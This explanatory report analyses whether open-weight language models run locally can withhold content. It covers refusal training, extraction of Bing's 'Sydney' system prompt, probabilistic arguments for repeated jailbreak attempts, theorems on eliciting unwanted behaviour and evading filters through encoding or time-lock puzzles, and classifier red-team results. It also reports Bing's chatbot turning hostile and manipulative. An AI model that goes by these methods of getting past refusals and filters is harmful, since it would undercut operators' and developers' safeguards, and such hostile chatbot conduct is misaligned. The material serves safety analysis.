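# Whether a locally run open-weight language model can be made to withhold content

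## What is claimed, and who the parties are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a company's computers. Other models are free for anyone to download and run at home. Developers train most models of both kinds to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A company that runs the model itself can also block a user who keeps asking, but nobody can block someone who runs a copy on their own computer. Some people conclude that such a copy can't reliably withhold anything it is able to produce.

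Whether they are right depends on how a request becomes a reply, and on who controls each step along the way.

### One request, run twice

For example, a hardware shop might put an assistant on its website, and a customer might ask it how to open a padlock without the key.

The shop pays for access to a model that another company runs, so the customer's message reaches that company's servers in readable form. Olejnik, in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, warns that users can't clearly see where their text goes next, since some smaller platforms relay it through several other services. His concern is privacy, but the same exposure lets a company check what people ask for.

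Software on the server then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next word. The context opens with the system prompt, which contains the shop's instructions to be polite, recommend its products and keep the staff discount code confidential. The conversation so far, including the model's own replies, comes next, followed by the new question about the padlock. The model has no other record of the exchange, so whoever controls the context controls all the information the model can use apart from what it learned in training.

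The software cuts this text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers fixed by training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines them as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. A long calculation combines the tokens with the weights and gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token based on those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the context and repeats the calculation until it picks a special marker that ends the reply.

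*The Silence of the LLaMbs*, a post on a personal blog, describes a small home experiment that shows the role of chance in a model's replies. The blogger ran 60 prompts through Gemma-3-1b-it, a small downloadable model from Google, and recorded the probability of the end marker at every step. One prompt asked the model to end the conversation at once. After the words "Okay, fine." the end marker had a probability of 61.3 percent, but the random draw went the less likely way and the reply continued with an offer of further help. Software can also take the most likely token every time. The same context should then give the same reply, and a user who wants a different one has to change the context.

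A refusal is produced in this same way, as a run of likely tokens, and refusal training makes those tokens likely. After the main phase of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, developers train it further to shape its behaviour. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that were rated well more likely. Bengio and colleagues point out that these ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for it to hold across everything users ask. The weights contain no separate list of forbidden answers for the program to check, and they still hold most of what the model learned about padlocks.

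For this reason, companies don't rely on the model alone. They can filter questions and answers, monitor the model's computation, and keep logs. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth, in which one safeguard may catch what another has missed. As a blunter fallback, companies can end the session, close the account or withdraw the model.

People have been able to run language models on their own laptops for some years. In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison told VentureBeat that many people had until recently thought a useful model needed $16,000 worth of video cards and a stack of 100 processors, but that models now ran on a laptop. A model run this way has to be open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, run them and alter them. By late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a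 year.

A model on a laptop generates text the same way as a hosted one. It converts the prompt into tokens, uses its weights to compute probabilities for the next token, and draws one. Almost nothing else from the hosted service remains. The question stays on the laptop, the customer decides whether to write a system prompt, and no filter runs unless the customer installs one. The effects of refusal training remain because they are stored in the weights, but the customer has those weights on disk and can train them further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

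### Four roles and three meanings of "local"

The padlock story involves four parties. The developer trained the model and decided whether to publish its weights. The provider runs the model on its own machines and serves it to others. The operator, here the shop, deploys it for some purpose and decides what it should withhold. The user asks the questions. One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is the developer, provider and operator of ChatGPT.

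Casper and colleagues use only three parties, a developer, a deployer and a downstream user. This report splits the deployer into a provider and an operator because the party that wants something withheld often lacks the power to enforce it. For example, a shop acting as operator may want its discount code kept secret, but only the provider, which runs the servers, can cut off a user's access.

People use the word "local" for at least three arrangements, and the roles fall differently in each.

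In the simplest case, someone runs the model on their own laptop. The user is also the operator, so they wrote any instruction to avoid a subject and can delete it. If anyone else wants the model to refuse, it's the developer, who lost control of that copy when the user downloaded it.

A hospital might instead run an open-weight model on its own server for the staff. The model is local in the sense that no patient data leaves the building. But the staff use it over a network and can't access the weights, and the hospital can log their questions or lock them out. For the staff, the model is effectively hosted, with the hospital as the provider. Only the server's administrators have the same control over the model as the laptop user.

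In the last arrangement, the model is part of a product, such as a phone app or a talking toy, and runs on the buyer's own device. The operator wants to withhold something from the device's owner, and any protection has to hold up on hardware the owner can open.

### What there is to withhold

The shop's assistant has three different things to keep back, and they behave quite differently under pressure.

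The model's knowledge of how to open a padlock is stored in its weights. The model learned it from its training text. Nobody at the shop added it, and nobody can locate it within the weights. The knowledge may also be patchy. A user who gets past a refusal gets whatever the model can produce, which may be wrong if the model is small and the subject is hard. If the developer kept the subject out of the training data, the weights may contain little about it.

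The discount code is text that the operator put in the context, so the model can copy it out word for word. The best-known leak of this kind involved a hosted model, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The blog post *I am Sydney* (2023) recounts that by February 2023 users had induced it to recite instructions marked as confidential, including a rule against disclosing its internal alias, Sydney. According to the same post, these chatbots insert plausible fabrications even when they summarise reliable sources, so a recited instruction needs checking too. On a local machine, a user who controls the software that assembles the context can read the context directly, without asking the model.

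The system prompt also tells the assistant not to discuss rival shops down the road. This information isn't secret, since the customer could look the rivals up in a minute, and if the assistant slips, the harm is embarrassment or a lost sale. The operator wants the model to behave a certain way, and a model that does so 99 times in 100 may be entirely satisfactory. That rate would be alarming if the model were meant to withhold instructions for building a weapon.

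### The argument

With the parties and the content sorted out, the case against local models comes down to four premises:

1. The content is within the model's reach, in its weights or in its context.
2. Refusal is a tendency, so on any attempt it has some probability above zero of failing.
3. The user may try without limit and may shape the context.
4. Nothing outside the model can stop the attempt.

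Conclusion: the content will come out.

The main step in the argument combines premises 2 and 3. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a refusal, a thousand attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five thousand have more than a 99 percent chance. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from one attempt to the next, which may not be true. A few published theorems try to justify the step more rigorously.

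The first two premises don't depend on where the model runs. Casper and colleagues say that both open and closed models can give way to prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, which showed that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling. That would be roughly 7 percent per try if the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed. They surely weren't, since people learn from failed attempts, but the figure still makes it hard to treat refusal as reliable protection.

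The other pair sets the local copy apart, and the argument here relies on Casper and colleagues, who discuss the same difficulties one by one. They call it "trivial" for a user to disable filters shipped alongside an open-weight model. No one can monitor use centrally, enforce a usage policy, or recall the model after release. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month at the time of Casper and colleagues' paper.

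The premises don't hold equally in all three arrangements. On the hospital's server, premises 3 and 4 fail for ordinary staff, so the argument doesn't apply to them. On the laptop, all four may well hold, but the person from whom the content is being withheld is also the person in charge, so it isn't obvious who loses anything if it comes out. The argument is strongest for the product on the buyer's device, provided the buyer can get around the device's limits.

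The argument also concerns a user who keeps asking the model for the content without changing its weights. Retraining the model is a shorter route. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning (further training on additional data) on enough examples will undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at most hope to make this laborious. The four premises therefore matter most for people who lack the skill or inclination to alter the weights, or whose device blocks access to them.

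### Where the argument comes from

No single text appears to set out all four premises and draw the conclusion, though parts of the argument appear separately. Writers on open-weight risk discuss the loss of outside control, but they worry mainly about tampering and misuse, and much less about a patient user with an unaltered copy. Researchers who study attacks provide evidence that refusals fail, but they mostly don't consider what changes when nobody is tracking the number of attempts.

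Online, the claim tends to appear in a much shorter form. In a popular comment in a forum discussion of the news story *DeepSeek's safety guardrails failed every test researchers threw at its AI chatbot*, one user argues that guard rails matter only while a company keeps its model closed, because anyone with the weights can remove them. The user concludes that building them for an open model is hardly worth much time. That conclusion goes beyond the four premises, because every determined user could succeed while most users never try.

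*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong named after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi, offers a reason why long conversations in particular should go wrong. A model trained on human writing has learned from many stories in which a well-behaved character turns out to have been pretending. A polite reply fits both a sincere assistant and a pretender, while a rude or rule-breaking reply fits only the pretender. One slip is therefore enough to show that the character is a pretender, but no number of polite replies can show that it is sincere. The essay conjectures that a chatbot will end up as the pretender if the conversation goes on long enough, and cites transcripts in which Bing's chatbot became hostile and stayed that way.

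Readers challenged this conjecture in the comments. In one example, the sincere character always writes A, the pretender writes A or B with equal chance, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A is then evidence for sincerity, and the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at one half, however long the conversation runs. Another reader replied that a model can take in only a limited stretch of text, so it loses old evidence. With a memory of ten letters, the probability of the pretender never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B is certain if the conversation never ends. The essay's author accepted the correction about memory and withdrew the word "inevitable", since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Other readers reported that ChatGPT went back to its usual manner soon after a lapse, which counts against the conjecture even for the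 chatbots of 2023.

One commenter noted that Microsoft's limit of six replies per conversation regularly gave Bing's chatbot a fresh start. A local copy has no such limit unless its user sets one. But the toy example shows that removing the limit doesn't guarantee a failure. If the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one attempt to the next, even endless attempts may never produce one. A fixed minimum chance above zero would rule this out, but premise 2 requires only that the chance be above zero on each attempt, which still lets it shrink toward zero.

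## Whether a model that can be asked without limit must give in

Suppose each try has the same chance, p, of getting past a refusal, and no try affects any other. The chance that n tries all fail is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The earlier figures for a one-in-a-thousand chance come from this formula. For any p above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches 1 as n grows, as long as p stays the same.

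A local user can come close to these conditions by asking the same question in a new conversation each time, which keeps the context identical and changes only the random draw. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) checked the formula against records of repeated attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. The formula held for each individual request. The average success rate across all the requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had an extremely low chance of success on each try. The exception was Meta's small Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the attempts allowed.

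The average success rate across requests can mislead. In a made-up case, half of the requests succeed about once in a hundred tries and the other half about once in a million. After 1,000 tries, nearly all of the first half have succeeded and almost none of the second, so the average is about 50 percent. Another 9,000 tries barely raise it. A user who wants one particular thing needs to know which half it's in, and can't learn that from the average.

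Users can also change the wording, which gives each try its own chance of success. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated these chances in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for large numbers of machine-written queries about dangerous substances. Many queries had a chance below one percent but above zero, including some that the model refused almost every time. Most of the risk tended to come from the few most effective queries. The researchers could forecast the highest chance among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to get than a complete and useful answer.

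When the chances differ, eventual success can be uncertain even if all of them are above zero. If successive independent tries have chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of ever succeeding is exactly one half. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, success is certain in the end. For independent tries, the outcome depends on whether the chances add up to a finite number. Premise 2 is true in both cases, so it can't show on its own that success is certain.

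The tries may also not be independent. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeating a prompt a thousand times gives the same answer each time. If the user keeps asking within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals stay in the context and can make the next refusal more likely.

The chance of success may also be exactly zero. The model gives every token some probability, but many programs discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, so a reply that needs a discarded token can't appear. Repetition won't reliably produce a fact the model never learned, either. A user can't easily tell a zero chance from a small one, because a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success still has a 37 percent chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

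### One conversation that never ends

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo conjectures that a polite chatbot will eventually turn out to be a pretender. The conjecture is about a single long conversation. Nardo calls the exposed pretender an attractor state, a state that the conversation doesn't leave once it enters.

Besides stories about deceivers, Nardo pointed to forum rules. A rule against discussing a subject suggests that people on the forum discuss it, and Nardo expected a model trained on forums to infer the same. Nardo also argued that specifying a character takes a great deal of information, but specifying its opposite then takes very little more, because most of the description carries over. Training a model to be a particular kind of assistant might therefore make the opposite kind easier to bring out.

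In the commenters' objection, a sincere character always writes A, and a pretender writes A or B with equal chance. If the two are equally likely at the start, the pretender's probability falls to 1/(2^n + 1) after n letters that are all A. As the number of letters grows, the chance of having seen a B tends to 50 percent because that was the pretender's initial probability.

The reply to this objection was that, with a memory of only ten letters, the pretender's probability never drops below 1/1,025. The chance of a B at each step is then at least half that, or 1 in 2,050, so the average wait for a B is about 2,050 more letters.

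But the wait depends heavily on the length of the memory. With a memory of 100 letters, the average wait in the same example is about 2.5 × 10^30 letters. At a hundred letters a second, generating that many would take more than fifty billion times the age of the universe.

A pretender that slips less often is harder to rule out. Suppose it misbehaves in only one reply in a hundred, and the model's memory holds the last hundred replies. A hundred polite replies lower the pretender's probability only from 50 to 27 percent. The next reply then has roughly a 0.27 percent chance of being a slip, so one should turn up within a few hundred replies. The finite-memory argument therefore matters in practice only if pretenders slip rarely compared with the length of the memory. The argument also assumes that the model weighs evidence as an ideal reasoner would, but Nardo claimed only that it does so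 roughly.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the idea of a state that a conversation never leaves more exactly. A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its present state. A language model with a limited context fits this description if the state is all the text it can currently read. Zekri and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such a chain visits each state with a fixed frequency, whatever the opening prompt. Once the context is full, the model can get from any full context to any other, given enough time. A conversation that has turned hostile will therefore eventually turn polite again.

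This also means that every text short enough to fit in the context will appear eventually. That doesn't prove premise 2, because it's equally true of someone hitting keys at random. They would in time type correct instructions for opening any padlock, but also far more incorrect ones, and a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which were correct. For GPT-3, a 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible one-token steps between contexts at about 10^9632.

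Even tiny models can take a long time to reach their long-run frequencies. The same researchers trained one with a three-digit memory on a sequence of zeros and ones. It needed about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness, and at a low level it still hadn't reached them after a million.

The proof requires every token to have a nonzero probability. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) similarly requires every context to be reachable from every other, in simpler models that read a fixed number of preceding tokens. Software that discards unlikely tokens can break the condition, and a conversation may then get stuck. It could get stuck in something other than misbehaviour, as in Nardo's example of a model that repeats one word forever.

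Readers disputed two other parts of the conjecture. Some pointed out that fiction also has many villains who reform or turn out to have been on the right side all along, so a rude reply doesn't quite rule out a decent character. Nardo agreed, but guessed that such characters carry little weight in a model. The essay also claims that training on human ratings can't remove pretenders, because they earn the same good ratings as sincere characters. One commenter replied that equal ratings give pretenders no advantage either, because a pretender that never shows itself during training does nothing that the training could strengthen.

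The discussion falls well short of establishing the conjecture as a law, but it suggests a different way for refusals to fail. One reply in the thread proposed that training has already removed the characters that slip at random, and that the remaining pretenders each wait for a particular phrase. If so, the user has to find that phrase, and asking repeatedly won't help much on its own.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

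Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions there is always a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour, and they give an upper limit on how long it has to be.

Their framework gives every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it is likely to write next. Wolf and colleagues then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved (P₊) and one ill-behaved (P₋):

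P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read any prompt. It must be above zero but can be arbitrarily small.

A second number, β, measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. In text written by the ill-behaved source, each new sentence tends to be more probable under that source than under the well-behaved one. The average natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities must stay above β, however long the text gets. The last number, γ, is negative and is the highest average score the ill-behaved source can reach after any prompt.

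Given these assumptions, choose any small margin ε. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

This works much like the updating in the A and B example. The odds that the model is following the ill-behaved source start at about α to 1. Each sentence typical of that source multiplies those odds by roughly e^β, so they become even after ln(1/α)/β sentences. The other two terms account for the extra text needed to make the ill-behaved source dominate.

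If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives about 28 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 14 more. With ε at 0.1, the remaining terms add about seven sentences in either case.

Repeating a bare request is far slower than using a well-chosen prompt. If the ill-behaved source came up once in a million tries and always complied, a user would need about 693,000 tries for an even chance of success. A well-chosen prompt of a page or two would achieve the same result. Within this framework, refusal training that makes misbehaviour rarer protects well against repetition but poorly against a user who knows what to write.

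Using two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in Meta's LLaMA family. Dividing the first by the second gives a leading term of about one to six sentences, so the β of 0.5 in the example favours the defender. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a model with refusal training, they estimated the leading term at three sentences, close to the length at which the model changed its behaviour.

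The paper also examines three ways to strengthen the defence. One is to add a system prompt with instructions to behave well, which raises the limit in proportion to the prompt's length. In the experiment, this delayed the change by about one sentence. Another is for the provider to generate several replies and show only the best-behaved one. Choosing from n replies adds ln(n)/β sentences to the limit, or about 14 for a thousand replies and a β of 0.5.

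The third defence is the conversation itself. Each time the model answers well, its answer joins the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved source. The user must then supply enough text to outweigh those answers as well as the original odds. Repeating a request the model keeps refusing may therefore work against the user. This is a problem for premise 3, which treats every further attempt as a gain.

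The assumptions are open to challenge. Treating a source of text as a mixture of a better and a worse part assumes very little, since any source can be divided that way. The result also needs the worse part to stay bad after every possible prompt, which is a much stronger assumption, because a model that has learned to imitate rude people has also learned that they sometimes calm down. The two parts must also remain distinguishable however long the text runs. Wolf and colleagues reply that a weaker version of the result holds if the difference fades slowly enough, though the prompt may then need to be longer.

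Nobody can measure α directly in a real model, because nobody can isolate the ill-behaved source and examine it. The researchers instead used a copy of the model that they had retrained to show the unwanted behaviour, so their estimates describe that copy. The estimates also concern expressions of attitude and may not apply to weapons instructions. A developer may have pushed the weight for those instructions far lower, or the two kinds of behaviour may differ in some way that the framework does not account for.

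The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the content is useful. The score measures how bad a sentence is as behaviour, and a confident but wrong set of instructions can score as badly as a correct one. A model that never learned the subject could meet every condition and still produce nothing useful. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and Wolf and colleagues say that longer outputs would need scores for whole paragraphs or replies, with different values of α and β.

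A proof that a working prompt exists within 28 sentences is little help to someone who has to search through all possible texts of that length to find it. To address this, the researchers prove that, under an added condition on how much the text varies, most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved source will work. Their retrained stand-in also produced prompts that worked on the original model. But anyone who has retrained a copy to misbehave can use that copy and no longer needs the original to give in.

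Limiting prompt length could work in principle. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a short maximum might act as a guardrail, since it takes a longer prompt to get unwanted output from a better-trained model. But a limit of a few sentences would make the model useless for most work, and on a laptop the user sets the limit, up to the most the model can handle.

The theorem supports a conditional form of premise 2. If training leaves a distinct, ill-behaved part of the model in place, some prompt will bring it out, and the prompt may be short. The developer can avoid this by removing that part altogether, which is much harder than making it rare.

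### Whether a filter can judge by meaning

If a model's own refusals are unreliable, a second program could check its inputs and outputs. This doesn't work on a laptop, because the user can delete the second program (Premise 4). The comparison with hosted models still depends on how well such filters can work, and some researchers have argued that they have theoretical limits.

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the censorship of language models, begins with requests for computer code. A program that runs a long calculation and then deletes all the files on a computer, for example, is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and no general method can decide that for every possible calculation. The paper relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 that extends this limit to any non-trivial question about what a program does. It follows that no filter can correctly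 sort all programs into the harmful and the harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory and handle finite texts. But they take the decades of difficulty in detecting viruses as a sign that the practical problem is also hard. Virus scanners are still useful despite their mistakes. A filter can also refuse any program it can't show to be safe, though it would then reject many harmless ones. The researchers have this trade-off in mind when they conclude that guarantees would require severe restrictions on usefulness.

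The second argument by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text in code is still forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose the model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. The filter therefore can't rule out that a permitted text encodes a forbidden one. They prove that the only consistent policies are then to allow everything or nothing.

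Some code does turn a guide to opening padlocks into a poem about geraniums, but a person would already need the guide to write that code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, and so have to use a general-purpose code. The result will often look like gibberish, which a filter can flag. In response, they give an example in which GPT-4-turbo exchanged encrypted messages with a user, and other models failed to classify its unsafe answers as harmful.

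A provider also sees the input, where the user has to explain the code to the model. The proof covers only a filter that checks outputs. The researchers offer no matching proof for inputs and rely instead on the difficulty of predicting what a set of instructions will do.

Even perfect judgement of what each request means would not stop a user from obtaining harmless pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. The user has to know how the pieces fit, so this helps people with some expertise more than complete beginners.

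Glukhov and colleagues propose that developers rely more on rules about form, which a program can check reliably. The hardware shop's discount code suits such a rule because a filter can search every reply for that exact string. The filter would miss the code in any altered form, but the operator would know exactly what it guarantees. Instructions for opening a padlock can be worded in too many ways for a string search to catch them all.

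Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography instead in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that must run significantly faster than the model it protects. They justify this condition by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of message that is quick to seal and slow to open. To open it, a computer must square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give N and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up.

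Ball and colleagues then imagine a program that writes innocent prompts, using random digits to choose its words. They replace those digits with a harmful request sealed in a puzzle, and the finished prompt still reads like any other innocent prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that spends less time on the prompt can't tell that it contains a puzzle. The same approach defeats some filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on.

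The proof shows that there are models for which no such filter works, but not that any existing model is one of them. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to look for sealed puzzles in its users' word choices. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, but they point out that a weakness in programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum also looked contrived until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That example is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbreakable, but it doesn't show how often filters fail.

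They prove a similar result for output filters, even those that run longer than the model. In that proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle, so nobody can recognise it by reading the answer. They have in mind something like a complicated business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Padlock instructions in plain English are easy to recognise, so the proof gives no reason to think that a filter must miss them.

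Neither paper therefore shows that a hosted model must produce a particular piece of content. A provider can accept some errors, check both prompts and responses, and use a filter as large as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. In a copy on a laptop, judgement can only be in the model, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies to the model if training has made the unwanted behaviour rare without removing it.

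## What ending a session achieves

Premise 4, that nothing outside the model can stop the attempt, is true of a laptop. This makes a laptop worse than a server at withholding content only if stopping attempts on a server prevents users from getting the content. Microsoft provided an early test in February 2023, when it began cutting off conversations with its Bing chatbot.

### Bing Chat's five turns

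Microsoft had opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers, and some of them had very long conversations with it. In one of these conversations, described in the news roundup *Bing Unbound*, a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires. It declared its love for him and told him that he and his spouse didn't love each other.

About a week and a half into the trial, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*, the chatbot thanked the user and asked them to click "New topic". The new session started with an empty context.

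Microsoft limited Bing chat sessions to five turns because, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions can "confuse" the underlying model. The company expected few people to mind, since most found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Search Engine Journal reported that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, well above the limit. Microsoft's follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, attributed the limit to a handful of cases that internal testing wouldn't typically have found. By then testers were already asking for longer chats, and *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, from Tom's Hardware, reported an increase to six turns.

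Bing could also end a chat before the limit. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) gives two causes. A separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could end the chat, and the chatbot's instructions were to stop responding when a conversation became confrontational. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often.

Microsoft was worried about the text that builds up in a long conversation, and starting a new session removes all of it. But this doesn't stop someone who wants one particular answer from trying again. With limits of five turns per session and 50 per day, that person could try in ten full sessions a day.

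### A race between a leak and an ending

Suppose that on each turn the content leaks with probability p, and the session ends without a leak with probability t. Otherwise the conversation continues, which has probability 1 − p − t. A leak on the first turn then has probability p, a leak on the second has probability (1 − p − t)p, a leak on the third has probability (1 − p − t)²p, and so on. Added together, these give the chance that the session ever leaks:

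p / (p + t)

Statisticians call this a case of competing risks, because whichever event comes first rules out the other.

With made-up values of p = 0.001 and t = 0.05, the chance that a session leaks is p/(p + t) = 0.001/0.051, or about 2 percent. On a laptop t is zero, so the chance is 1, and a leak is certain eventually as long as p stays the same.

If each session has a 2 percent chance of a leak, the repeated-tries formula gives a 50 percent chance of at least one leak over 35 sessions. Sessions average about 20 turns, so this takes roughly 690 turns, about as many as a user would need for an even chance in a single uninterrupted conversation. Ending sessions therefore only annoys a user who can freely open new ones.

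If the provider closes the account after three ended sessions, the chance of a leak stays just under 6 percent. But a user who can open twelve such accounts gets 36 sessions, which brings the chance back to about 50 percent. Termination therefore protects content only if the provider can recognise a returning user. To make that possible, each account has to be tied to something that is hard to get in quantity, such as a payment card or a verified identity.

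Bing's daily limit slowed users down but did not lock them out. With the same p, a user who takes 50 turns a day has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding each day, and an even chance of succeeding at least once in two weeks. That may be long enough for a provider to notice what the user is doing.

The formula assumes that both probabilities stay the same on every turn and in every session. It also assumes that a leak and an ending never happen on the same turn, so a filter has to act before the text reaches the user's screen. Finally, it assumes that sessions don't affect one another, the user never gives up, and a single leak is enough.

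The user's behaviour can also change t. Only the ratio of p to t matters, so someone who asks in a less alarming way might cut t to 0.005 without changing p, which would raise the chance per session to 17 percent. If the provider instead catches half of all turns, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

Ending sessions hinders a project that needs many answers more than one that needs a single answer. Suppose a user's method gets an answer on half of all turns, and the session ends on one turn in twenty. The chance of getting one answer before the session ends is about 91 percent, but the chance of getting eight is about 47 percent. The user still keeps any answers already obtained, and can collect the rest in a later session if the provider allows one.

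### How well hosted safeguards hold

Besides filtering text and ending sessions, a provider can limit how fast anyone sends requests, search its logs for patterns that are not visible in any single message, and repair a safeguard after someone has broken it. Most of the detailed public measurements of safeguards concern classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic of a pair of classifiers, one reading the user's input and the other reading the model's output as it appeared. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They focused on universal jailbreaks because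 people without training would need many reliable answers to make a weapon, and couldn't check the answers themselves.

The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model provides. One report looked like a success at first, but it was caused by a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the output. The classifier only produces a score, and other software on the server has to act on it and stop the reply.

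This prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 percent of the attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent with the classifiers in place.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question had more than 300,000 chats, or roughly 900 each on average, and Anthropic estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total.

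Anthropic points out that these people had advantages a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. In the earlier test, Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, and the classifiers blocked every one of them at least three times. A provider that closed accounts after three blocks could have shut them all out. The two tests therefore show how well classifiers resist people who are allowed to keep trying, which is only part of a hosted model's protection.

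Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) found that a classifier that reads only the output can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the question, so they switched to one that reads both together. In their final version, a detector that needs very little compute checks every exchange using the guarded model's own internal calculations, and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. They had people attack four systems with eight questions, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail the unguarded model would give.

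| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The one successful attack on the final version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of effort. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

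The final version has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it with much confidence. If attempts were independent, a system as weak as the one in the first row would show at most one vulnerability in about 12 percent of tests of this size. The bounty hunters may also have been less capable than the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

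Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. The researchers tested two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older system, using Claude Opus 4 and a set of difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32 percent with the other. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to the answers.

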